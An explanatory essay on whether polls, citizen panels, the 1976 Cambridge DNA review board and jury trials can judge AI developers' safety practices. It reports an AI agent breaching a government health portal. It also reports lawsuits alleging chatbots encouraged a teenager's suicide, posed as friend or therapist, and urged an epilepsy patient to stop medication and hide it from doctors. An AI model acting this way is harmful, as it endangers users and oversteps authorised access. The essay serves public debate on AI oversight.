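Pollsters often ask the public about AI, and some developers do too, but most people never see a developer's test results or incident records. These surveys can measure how worried people are about AI, which institutions they trust to deal with it, or what they think of a named developer's safety practices. Most polls measure worry or trust, and neither shows whether a particular developer's safeguards work.

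### How worried people are

In a 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of American adults said AI was developing "too fast". *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) adds that 27% answered "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) dates the poll to 24–28 September. The public learned about OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal the same week.

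People were almost as worried in January, before OpenAI's agents broke into anything, so the 64% may not be a judgement on what developers did that summer. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports a poll of 1,005 registered voters on 23–26 January, in which 60% thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. The two polls used slightly different questions and sampled slightly different groups, so comparing them could miss a real change. But if several breaches barely changed the figure, it is a poor measure of how well any developer prevents them.

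People also worry about things that no safety practice would fix. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, said his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, which an audit of a developer's security wouldn't ease.

Some polls measure what people want the government to do. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to allow time for safeguards. Austin doesn't give the exact questions, the sample or the dates. If the Journal put both kinds of pause in one question, someone who just didn't want a data centre nearby could have said yes.

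A survey question is more informative when it mentions a drawback. Austin also cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But people who already think AI is moving too fast may not see slower development as a drawback. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey that named more obvious drawbacks, such as higher bills for taxpayers. As the headline suggests, people were less keen on some protections when they had to accept a trade-off.

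### Whom people trust

Pollsters get very different results when they ask who should look after AI safety, partly because they ask different questions. In April and May 2025, Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, asked 2,036 Americans between 29 January and 4 February 2026 whom they trust to govern AI (*AI Governance*). Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports on interviews with 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May. *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), by the polling company Verasight, reports on a survey of 1,690 adults on 18–19 June.

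| Survey | What it asked | Independent experts | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Who should run safety tests | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Fathom | Whom people trust to govern AI | 71% | 51% for federal agencies, 37% for elected officials | 61% |
| Fox News | Who should have a great deal of responsibility | Not reported | 51% for the federal government | 54% |
| Verasight | Who is more trusted to determine whether a model is safe | Not offered | 30% | 14% for Anthropic |

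The figures for companies run from 14% to 61%. In the first three surveys, people could favour several institutions, while Verasight made them pick one or say they didn't know enough. The questions also measure different things. For example, a voter can think the tech industry should take responsibility for AI safety because they don't trust it to do so unless forced.

Independent experts came first in both surveys that report a figure for them. Fathom has an interest in that result, but Gallup's similar figure makes it more credible. Neither result shows who counts as independent. People who want independent experts to run the tests might change their minds if they learned that the developer was paying those experts.

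In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) asked 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 who they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "None of the above". Sargent and colleagues treat this as having no opinion, though some of these people may have firmly believed that nobody on the list deserved their trust. Among those who did choose, more than half picked a partnership, either between several countries or between government and business.

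The same survey shows how wording can push people towards an answer. Respondents rated how important it was that the most capable AI systems be "overseen by a responsible entity", and 78% gave a score of at least 6 out of 10. Few people would object to oversight by an entity described as responsible.

Survey questions about companies are often too broad to show much about what people think of AI developers. In a survey of 3,007 adults on 5–12 May 2025, Gallup (2025) found that 31% trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly. Gallup (2026) reports that trust has since fallen. But "businesses" includes a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot, so someone could distrust businesses in general and still trust Anthropic, or the reverse.

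Trust in government depends heavily on who is in power. The Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found in a February survey that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI effectively. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), only 31% of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with a global average of 54%. Yet 77% of the voters in Fox News' May poll called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. Many Americans therefore seem to want the government to regulate AI even though they don't trust it to do so responsibly.

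### A poll that named a developer

Verasight's survey came closest to asking people to judge one developer. When Anthropic and the US government were disagreeing in June 2026 about whether a new model was safe, Verasight asked people which of the two they trusted more to determine this. Thirty percent chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, while 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

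Verasight's report *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) leads with the finding that twice as many people trusted the government. This is accurate but leaves out the most common answer, which was sensible because few respondents could have seen any evidence about the model and many had never heard of the product. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 90% of the same sample had heard of ChatGPT but only 51% had heard of Claude.

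Even respondents who chose a side were saying which judge they trusted, not whether the model was safe. Republicans preferred a Republican government to Anthropic by 38% to 9%, a much wider gap than in the sample as a whole. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Republicans and Democrats use the same ChatGPT with the same filters, so the quality of its safeguards can't explain why the gap grew.

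Pollsters could get better evidence about a developer by asking people what has happened to them, such as whether they have ever reported a dangerous answer and whether anyone replied. Most people would have no such experience, but the rest would be describing part of a safety practice they had seen first-hand.

### Why experts and the public disagree

The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts between August and October 2024, and published a comparison in April 2025. It found most of the experts through the programmes of AI conferences. The experts were far more hopeful about AI. According to Stanford HAI's summary, 84% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care, compared with 44% of the public. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%.

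One explanation is that the public knows less, which must be true of some questions. Two groups can also disagree because they mean different things by risk, as the psychologist Paul Slovic showed in *Perception of Risk* (1987). He compared how several groups of Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first and X-rays 22nd, while experts in risk assessment ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays 7th.

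The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of how many people each activity killed in a year. Lay people could estimate deaths reasonably well when asked, but they considered other things when they ranked risks. They rated a danger as greater if it was hard to control, could kill many people at once, or harmed people who got little benefit from the activity. They were also more wary of dangers that were new, hard to observe or slow to appear.

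Suppose one AI system will contribute to 100 separate deaths next year, while another has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 deaths at once. The expected number of deaths is the same, because 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. Someone who understands this might still accept the first system and ban the second because they think losing a whole town is worse than losing the same number of people across a country, and expertise in machine learning doesn't show that they are wrong.

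In *The Laws of Fear* (2002), a review of a book by Slovic, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued instead that when ordinary people and experts disagree about risk, ordinary people have often got the facts wrong. For example, they may notice a technology's dangers but forget what they would lose without it. Both explanations are plausible, and a survey can help to distinguish them by asking people how much harm they expect and how much they would accept. If their estimates match the experts' but they still object, the disagreement is about values.

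Some disagreements between experts and the public are clearly about facts that can eventually be checked. Stanford HAI reports that experts expected 30% of American adults to use an AI companion daily by 2040, while the public expected 20%.

Experts also have their own interests, because their careers depend on AI. In Pew's survey, 39% of the experts who worked for private companies had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts at universities, the figure was 60%, close to the public's 59%. Lack of knowledge can't explain the academics' doubts. It's more likely that working for a company makes people trust companies more, or that people who trust companies are more willing to work for them.

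### What developers ask the public

Pollsters ask people what they think of AI, but developers have also asked them how it should behave. In 2023 Anthropic ran a project called Collective Constitutional AI with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into technology. About 1,000 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals, contributing 1,127 statements and casting more than 38,000 votes.

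Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, a list of principles that it uses to train a model. About half of the ideas in it overlapped with those in Anthropic's own constitution. The company then trained one small model on each list and compared them. The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias in tests and did about as well in maths and language. Anthropic kept its own constitution, but later added a principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the version used for its Claude 3 models.

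OpenAI's exercise two years later was more indirect. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, judged answers to prompts on subjects where people's values differ. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices.

The participants ranked the answers without reading the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec, then compared the two sets of rankings. They agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

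The 80% is weaker evidence of public support than it sounds. If OpenAI compared the answers two at a time, random choices would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI also chose the prompts, and all the participants had to read English. The model that stood in for the Spec had already learned from human preferences, which might partly explain why it agreed with people. OpenAI acknowledges most of these problems.

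The company then drafted changes to the Spec, some written by a researcher and others by a model, and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a brief news item, reports that the updates concerned political content. OpenAI didn't go back to the participants to check that the changes were what they had meant. It has since said in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in more work of this kind.

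Meta has worked with Stanford University on forums whose participants, like members of citizen panels, hear from experts before they answer. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Rose (2026) explains that these have grown into an effort by several companies to ask people around the world how to design AI. Rose worked at Meta during the partnership, so he has some reason to think well of it. But he also suggests a new public council that could move from giving input to providing oversight, which implies that the forums don't yet provide oversight.

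All these exercises concerned how AI products should work or what they should say. None asked people to judge the developer's tests, security or response to incidents, so a developer can't cite them as public approval of its safety practices.

### Who gets asked during ordinary development

These consultations are unusual enough for companies to publicise them. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) studied everyday practice by surveying 130 people who build AI systems commercially and interviewing ten of them. Most of the survey questions were about one system that the respondent had worked on.

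| Group | Respondents who said their system affected it | Respondents who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| General public | 28% | 4% |
| Affected people who don't use the system | 32% | 11% |

So at most one in seven of the respondents whose systems affected the public had involved it, while 58% of all respondents had involved typical users. Kallina and colleagues did not find that respondents were significantly more likely to involve a group when they expected to affect it. But only about five respondents had involved the public at all, so the researchers could easily have missed a real difference.

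The interviews suggest why. Companies mostly wanted to know whether customers would buy the product and find it easy to use, and they usually tested prototypes and usability. By then, managers had decided what the system was for. None of the interviewees had seen users or other affected people help choose a system's purpose. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, but found that managers would do "a bit" only when bad press threatened the company's numbers.

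Kallina and colleagues read 56 guidance documents for the industry from 29 organisations, including governments and international bodies. They found that 26 of the organisations recommended involving people in order to share power over decisions, but only 11% of the survey's respondents named giving affected people a say as a reason for involving them.

The respondents worked in many industries, and the researchers recruited most of them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The results therefore show little about the few companies that build the most advanced models. They are better evidence about the smaller firms that supply software to hospitals and city governments.

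### Being asked and having power

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on housing and urban policy for the US government, distinguished being heard from having power in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Her ladder has eight rungs. Officials only pretend to involve people on the bottom two (manipulation and therapy). People can hear and speak on the next three (informing, consultation and placation), but officials still make the decision. People share or hold power only on the top three (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

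Arnstein gave attitude surveys as an example of consultation, and warned that consultation alone doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on what people say. A hospital would be consulting its patients if it surveyed them about how strict its chatbot's overdose filter should be, then decided for itself. If patients' representatives and managers had to agree on the setting, that would be a partnership. Under citizen control, the patients would run the service.

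By this standard, both Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the public. OpenAI says that public input is less likely to change the rules near the top of its hierarchy, which bind everyone because customers and users can't override them.

OpenAI gives several reasons for keeping the final decision. People judged single answers, so they may not have considered what would happen if a model gave the same kind of answer to millions of people. Someone might like a persuasive political message tailored to one voter without wanting a campaign to send a different one to every voter. A rule can also be popular but unworkable, for example if it depends on the model reliably guessing what a user intends.

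These are good reasons not to turn a survey's results directly into rules. A higher rung on Arnstein's ladder also isn't always better, because a thousand strangers who have each judged at most 20 prompts know too little to run a safety team. But a company could use the same reasons to ignore any result it dislikes. OpenAI reduced this problem by publishing the participants' answers, so outsiders can check what they asked for. A developer could go further and still keep control by promising, before it sees the results, to explain publicly why it rejected any widely supported proposal.

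Developers could also ask about safety practices that people can judge without technical knowledge. For example, OpenAI took about four weeks to tell anyone affected about its agent's breach of the Australian portal. Australians could say how long they would be willing to wait for that email even if they don't understand how the agent got in.

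## Can lay panels and juries judge technical safety once they see the evidence?

Most people who answer surveys about AI have never seen evidence about a developer's safety practices. In 1976, by contrast, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a group of residents to study the safety of a new kind of laboratory for several months before giving a verdict. Harvard wanted to build the laboratory for recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genes from one organism to the DNA of another. Scientists disagreed about whether an altered microbe could escape and make people ill.

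On 23 June the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that funds medical research, released safety guidelines for such work. They graded laboratories by physical containment, from P1 to P4, and Harvard's would be P3. The city council held its first public hearing the same day. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a historical study of the dispute, recounts how the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if this happened in his home town. The dean admitted he would sympathise with the mayor.

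After a second hearing, the council voted 5–4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended the halt by another three months. It also asked for a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

### Residents who weren't quite laypeople

The City of Cambridge (1976) left the choice of members to its manager, James Sullivan. He decided against mixing supporters and opponents with neutral residents, because both sides would try to sway the neutral ones. He also rejected a board of scientists, because scientists had started the dispute and most of those who understood it had already made up their minds.

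Sullivan picked residents from different walks of life, including a nun who worked for a hospital, a structural engineer, a businessman who had been mayor, a public health nurse, the city's health commissioner and an infectious disease doctor. *A Controversy On Tape*, another historical study, also lists Sheldon Krimsky, an expert on science policy. Accounts of the board's size range from seven to nine members.

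Nobody on the board did research in biology, but the infectious-disease doctor knew a lot about how microbes spread. By Collins and Evans's standard, he was an expert on part of the problem. The board is therefore better evidence of how mixed groups of residents judge technical safety than of how people with no relevant training do.

The board could hire consultants and request laboratory plans, as well as reports from the safety committees at Harvard and MIT. Sullivan's letter gave it no power to compel answers, but the universities had a strong reason to cooperate because the city was blocking their experiments. Cambridge Day reports that members met twice a week for four months and ran the board like a jury. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and 25 hours of deliberation.

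The members agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 the council turned almost all their recommendations into law. Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research* that Vellucci proposed a complete ban, but when this failed he joined the other eight councillors in voting for the rules.

City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding in the city and added requirements, most of which came from the board:

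- Institutions had to write a safety manual and train all laboratory staff.
- Their safety committees had to include technicians and at least one community representative with no ties to the institution.
- P3 experiments had to use bacteria that scientists had weakened so that they were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.
- Institutions had to check the purity of their bacteria and test whether the organisms they made resisted common antibiotics.
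- They had to look for escaped organisms in their workers, including in their intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city.

A new city committee would review research proposals, visit laboratories and set up a way for staff to report violations. The city could fine an institution $200 a day for breaking the rules and could close its laboratory. It banned experiments that the NIH considered too risky for P3 laboratories even with weakened bacteria.

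### Did Cambridge vindicate lay judgement?

An opinion article in the Observer (2026) calls the result "one of the great quiet vindications of public trust". It argues that ordinary people weighed a frightening technology sensibly, and that their clear rules drew biotechnology companies to the city.

The companies' arrival is weak evidence about safety, because a city can attract an industry without judging its risks well, and the companies also had Harvard and MIT nearby. The original board hadn't settled the rules for them either, and in 1980 the council revived it to study commercial manufacture (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*).

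No epidemic followed in Cambridge or in cities where scientists did similar work without Cambridge's extra rules, so the lack of an accident can't show that the board made the research safer.

The board's main verdict also matched the NIH's, so a board that deferred to federal experts would have reached nearly the same one. Cambridge Day says the scientists who favoured the research had the more polished argument and that the existing data supported them. We can't tell from the verdict which of these persuaded the members.

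The additions are better evidence of the board's judgement. Members didn't need molecular biology to see that written rules don't help much if technicians haven't learned them or can't report a colleague who breaks them. The National Library of Medicine singles out the mandatory training and the technicians' places on safety committees as points where Cambridge went beyond the federal guidelines. The Harvard Crimson reported in January 1977 that scientists as different as George Wald, a critic of the research, and Matthew Meselson had praised the board. That suggests members had listened to both sides, though scientists can admire a careful hearing without thinking it caught every danger.

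George Church, a Harvard geneticist who took part in the early research, thinks the debate focused on microbes escaping by accident and almost completely ignored deliberate misuse, such as terrorists making them. The scientists on both sides also concentrated on accidents, so the board heard little that would have led it to ask about misuse.

The Cambridge case suggests that residents with time, some relevant experience and access to experts who disagree can understand a technical dispute and improve the rules. It doesn't show that they can find a danger all their witnesses have overlooked.

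### How a citizen panel works today

Sullivan chose the Cambridge board himself. Modern organisers usually try to avoid this by using sortition, which means choosing members by lot. A typical panel works like this:

1. The organisers invite a large random sample of people.
2. They draw members from those who accept, in a way that matches the population's mix of age, sex, education and region.
3. Members read a briefing and question expert witnesses.
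4. They discuss the evidence in small groups, usually with a facilitator who stops a few people from dominating.
5. They agree or vote on recommendations, and the body that set up the panel decides what to do with them.

DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* counts more than 1,000 such processes worldwide. A lottery partly answers Himmelreich's objection about the burden of participation, though people who can't get time off work may still decline.

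A panel's size matters if a risk falls mainly on a small group. Suppose 2% of people belong to a religious minority whose places of worship an AI system mislabels. A panel of 12 drawn at random has a 0.98^12 ≈ 78% chance of including none of them. For a panel of 100, the chance is 0.98^100 ≈ 13%. Organisers can reserve places for such a group, but only if they already know that the risk affects it.

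Some organisers ask panel members the same questions before and after they deliberate. Suppose support for a rule rises from 40% to 60% among members. If it also rises from 40% to 45% over the same weeks in a similar group that heard no evidence, perhaps because of the news, the panel accounts for about 15 points of the change. This doesn't show that members moved towards a better answer, since a one-sided briefing could have the same effect.

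### What panels on AI have done so far

Meta has run some of the largest forums on technology. In 2022 it worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team to have nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries discuss harassment in virtual reality online in small groups. It held forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 participants from several countries. Participants discussed questions such as how open chatbots should be with users and how long companies should keep data.

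These figures come from Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which doesn't report how participants' opinions changed or whether Meta changed a product as a result. Landemore admires the forums as proof that deliberation can work on a large scale, but calls for a permanent institution to replace what she calls one-off pilots. The figures show that a company can get thousands of strangers to discuss a difficult subject, but not that those people can judge the company's tests or security.

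The Observer article credits Ireland's citizens' assemblies with breaking decades of deadlock over abortion and same-sex marriage. But Irish voters had to decide what they thought was right, while a panel judging a developer's safeguards would also have to establish the facts.

### An assembly to set the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a citizens' assembly to help slow the development of the most advanced AI. Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. With Andrew Sorota, the two had already argued in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023) for choosing citizens at random to help govern AI.

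Landemore and Tang start with the race among AI companies and the race between the United States and China. They think these races are closer to a stag hunt than to the prisoner's dilemma many people see in them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing whatever the other does. Hunters in a stag hunt can catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts, but one who leaves to chase a hare gets a small, certain meal and ruins the hunt for the others. Each hunter would rather catch the stag and leaves only for fear that another will.

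Here is an example, with invented numbers, of why the difference matters. Suppose slowing down is worth 4 to a company if its rival slows down too and 0 if the rival races, while racing is worth 3 either way. If the company thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, which beats racing when *p* is above 75%. Outside checks that raised *p* from 50% to 90% would change the company's decision without any threat of punishment.

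Now suppose that racing while the rival slows down is worth 5, because the winner gains control of a huge market. Racing is then worth 3 + 2*p* on average, which is more than the 4*p* from slowing down for any *p*. Better information about the rival no longer helps, and only a rule with penalties would. Landemore and Tang's argument therefore depends on whether companies and governments value shared safety more than a lead. Some executives say they do, but a company hoping to get ahead would say the same.

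Landemore and Tang think that rivals can trust each other only if they have verification and a witness they all find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, who could provide some verification. But the companies would hire these evaluators and set the limits they judge against, so a rival government would have little reason to believe them. Landemore and Tang therefore propose an assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of the companies and national governments.

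An assembly's members couldn't inspect a training run, so like the Cambridge board, they would have to rely on specialists for the facts. They could contribute more to judging how much risk is worth accepting. Independence from governments would make the assembly's findings more credible but leave it with no power to enforce anything. That is a minor problem in a stag hunt, where each party does best by cooperating if the others do, but a serious one in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by defecting whatever the others do.

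A global assembly would also take years to build. In her August essay, Landemore suggests starting with AI models that interview enormous numbers of people and draft a statement of what those people want from AI. People would then revise the draft in online discussions, then in national assemblies, and finally in a global one. She accepts that the models may distort what people tell them, citing an *Economist* investigation that found models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person in 88 countries. She proposes using several models that can disagree with each other and letting people correct the draft later.

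### A council to choose constitutions

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a more limited job for a panel. A lottery would pick 100 Americans for two-year terms. After a three-month briefing, they would choose three constitutions for training models. A company that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train its model on one of them.

The members would choose constitutions from proposals by AI companies and research organisations, and from any proposal by the public with at least 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would check the proposals for gaps and test how models trained on them behaved. If models became more capable and a constitution no longer seemed adequate, CAISI could call the council back to amend it.

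Frazier's plan has a practical advantage over a purely advisory panel because companies that ignored the council would lose business. The Pentagon used the same kind of buying power in its dispute with Anthropic. Under Frazier's plan, a group of citizens would have some control over that power, though Congress or the president would first have to grant them that control.

The council would judge principles, which lay people can reasonably do, but principles are only one part of safety. They don't protect a model's weights from theft, for example, and a model trained on a constitution might not follow it. CAISI's tests could catch some of these failures, so the council would still depend on specialists to tell it whether the principles it chose had worked.

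### Briefings, speed, secrecy and capture

Whoever writes a panel's briefing can influence its verdict. In Frazier's plan, experts from government and industry would compile the training materials, so the companies being judged would help train the panel. Cambridge dealt with this by giving members substantial material from both sides and letting them seek their own advice. That works when the two sides disagree openly, but it wouldn't have solved the problem Church describes, because neither side was pressing the board to think about deliberate misuse.

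Panels are also slow. The Cambridge board took over four months, while OpenAI had to stop a training run within hours in September 2026. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that an assembly is a poor choice for diagnosing a technical incident, which needs specialists and speed. But it could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether they stayed within those limits. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, which advocates such panels, claims that they can reconvene quickly enough to keep up with the technology. That may be true of a panel whose members already know the subject, but a new panel would need to learn it first.

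Some evidence is dangerous to share. A panel that saw how attackers get past a filter could leak the method, and the risk grows with the number of members. But members often don't need such details. An independent tester could tell them that a filter stopped 98 of every 100 attacks without describing the two that got through. The members would have to trust the tester, so they should have a say in choosing the tester.

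Companies might also try to capture a panel by winning its members over to their interests. Selection by lot makes this harder, because lobbyists can't know in advance whom to court and members don't need campaign donations. But Frazier's councillors would serve for two years, which gives lobbyists plenty of time once the names are known. Shorter terms would help, but members would gain less experience.

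A developer can also capture a panel by choosing its question, even without influencing any of the members. For example, it might ask a hundred people how friendly its chatbot should be and then advertise that the public helped make it safe. One remedy is to let members add their own questions and require the developer to answer them publicly.

Another drawback of a small panel is that everyone else misses the evidence. The panel's verdict won't reassure many people if they have never heard of the panel. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that researchers focus too much on temporary assemblies and should study the lasting publics that shape how people behave together.

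### What a jury can see

A jury is also a small group of lay people who hear evidence and deliberate. Unlike most panels, it judges a particular company after a harm, and it may see documents that the company wanted to keep private. In an American lawsuit, a process called discovery lets each side demand relevant records from the other and question witnesses under oath before the trial. If a developer refuses to hand over its test results or emails about a launch, the judge can order it to.

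Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The widow of one victim claims that ChatGPT either failed to "connect the dots" in the suspect's conversations or was never properly designed to recognise the threat. A family can't tell from the conversations alone which is true, but the developer's records might show it.

Under California law, jurors can find a product's design defective if it was less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Ordinary people are well placed to apply the first test. For the second, they need specialists to explain whether a safer design was possible and what drawbacks it would have had for users, but they must still weigh the risks and benefits themselves.

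### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. The company runs Character.AI, a service on which people talk to chatbots that play characters. Garcia's lawyers said the service had few if any ways to protect her son or to tell an adult how often he used it and what the conversations contained. LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026) also reports her claim that the chatbot misleadingly presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist.

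These are partly claims about missing safety practices. A jury could have compared them with the company's records, but the case never reached one. In January 2026 Garcia agreed to settle with the company, its two founders and Google, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The companies also agreed to settle four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). That period ended in April.

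When Google and Character.AI moved to settle lawsuits over harm to teenagers, they kept the terms private, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. A settlement can compensate a family sooner and spare it a painful trial, but the public gets no jury verdict on whether the safeguards were adequate and may not see evidence from the company's files.

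### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) asks for a jury and accuses OpenAI of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They claim ChatGPT encouraged Adam to kill himself, and cite logs in which they say it validated his most self-destructive thoughts.

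The Raines' most specific claim about a safety practice involves copyright. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they say that OpenAI has technology that blocks requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Without knowing how a model works, a juror can follow the argument that a company able to block one could also block the other.

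The comparison may still mislead, because recognising a request for a famous song's lyrics is probably easier than recognising a suicidal teenager, who might say he is writing a story. A stricter block could also cut off someone who would have accepted help. OpenAI's engineers could explain these difficulties to a jury, and its internal test results might show whether the company had measured them before the lawsuit or only thought of them afterwards.

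OpenAI denies responsibility and says that any harm was at least partly the result of Adam's "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. Internal documents could also help jurors judge this defense. If they showed that OpenAI's staff had tested conversations like Adam's before the launch, jurors would have reason to doubt that his use was unforeseeable. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI published plans to block harmful content better and make emergency services easier to reach. The plans show that OpenAI saw room for improvement, but they don't by themselves prove that the earlier safeguards were negligent.

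The Raines' case is now part of a much larger group. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 13 lawsuits so that the courts could handle shared legal questions and discovery together, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). The cases then had to wait for a trial judge. By July there were about two dozen, and lawyers expected 50 or more, Swift reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). He thought the litigation could last for years.

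Neither lawsuit has tested how well jurors judge a developer's safety practices. *Garcia* settled before trial, and no verdict in *Raine* had been reported by autumn 2026. A federal judge scheduled a jury trial for April 2026 on Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI, but those claims concerned the company's promise to remain a nonprofit (Swift, 2026, *Musk, OpenAI for-profit dispute gets late April date for California jury trial*).

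### Which cases reach a jury

Jurors see only harms that somebody can recognise and trace to a company. A parent can find a son's conversations with a chatbot, but the patients whom a hospital program passed over had no such evidence to take to a lawyer. Jurors also judge a danger after someone has died, which may make it look more obvious than it did beforehand. They hear little about people the same chatbot helped unless the developer presents that evidence, and they may not believe it.

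Different juries may also reach opposite conclusions from much the same evidence. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, and lawsuits blame ChatGPT for both deaths. The case over his mother's death is in California state court, and the case over his own is in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to put the federal case on hold for the state one, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), so two juries could each end up judging ChatGPT's design.

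A newer lawsuit relies on OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company published voluntarily. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly gave her a 25-day plan for coming off her medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. Under the Spec, users can't override the rule against reproducing copyrighted text, but the guidance on regulated medical advice has less authority. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that her parents' lawyers argue medication deserved the same firm limit.

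OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since withdrawn the model Wan used. As of October, it had not answered the claims in court. If the case goes to trial, jurors will be able to compare the two rules without a court having to order their release, because OpenAI had already published both. Other developers may decide it is safer to publish less, and courts would then have to order more of them to hand over their rules.

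## How can expert and lay judgements be combined?

Citizen panels and juries mostly hear about safety from specialists who have already decided what to study. If a developer has tested whether its chatbot explains how to make a poison, but not how it answers a lonely teenager, a panel can discuss the results carefully and still miss the danger to the teenager. The US National Research Council's *Understanding Risk* (1996) argues that the people a decision affects should help choose the questions before the experts start work.

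### Analysis and deliberation

In analysis, as the committee defines it, experts answer factual questions with rigorous methods that others can repeat. In deliberation, people discuss a problem, raise concerns and try to persuade each other. Agencies had tended to finish the analysis and then summarise it for whoever had to decide. The committee wanted both activities at each step:

1. **Formulate the problem.** Officials, experts and the people affected discuss what the decision is and what they could lose.
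2. **Choose the options and outcomes to study.** The outcomes can include fairness or property values as well as deaths and illness.
3. **Gather information.** Experts do the measuring, and people who know the situation check whether the assumptions are realistic.
4. **Put the findings together.** Participants discuss what the results mean and how far to rely on them, and return to an earlier step if something is missing.

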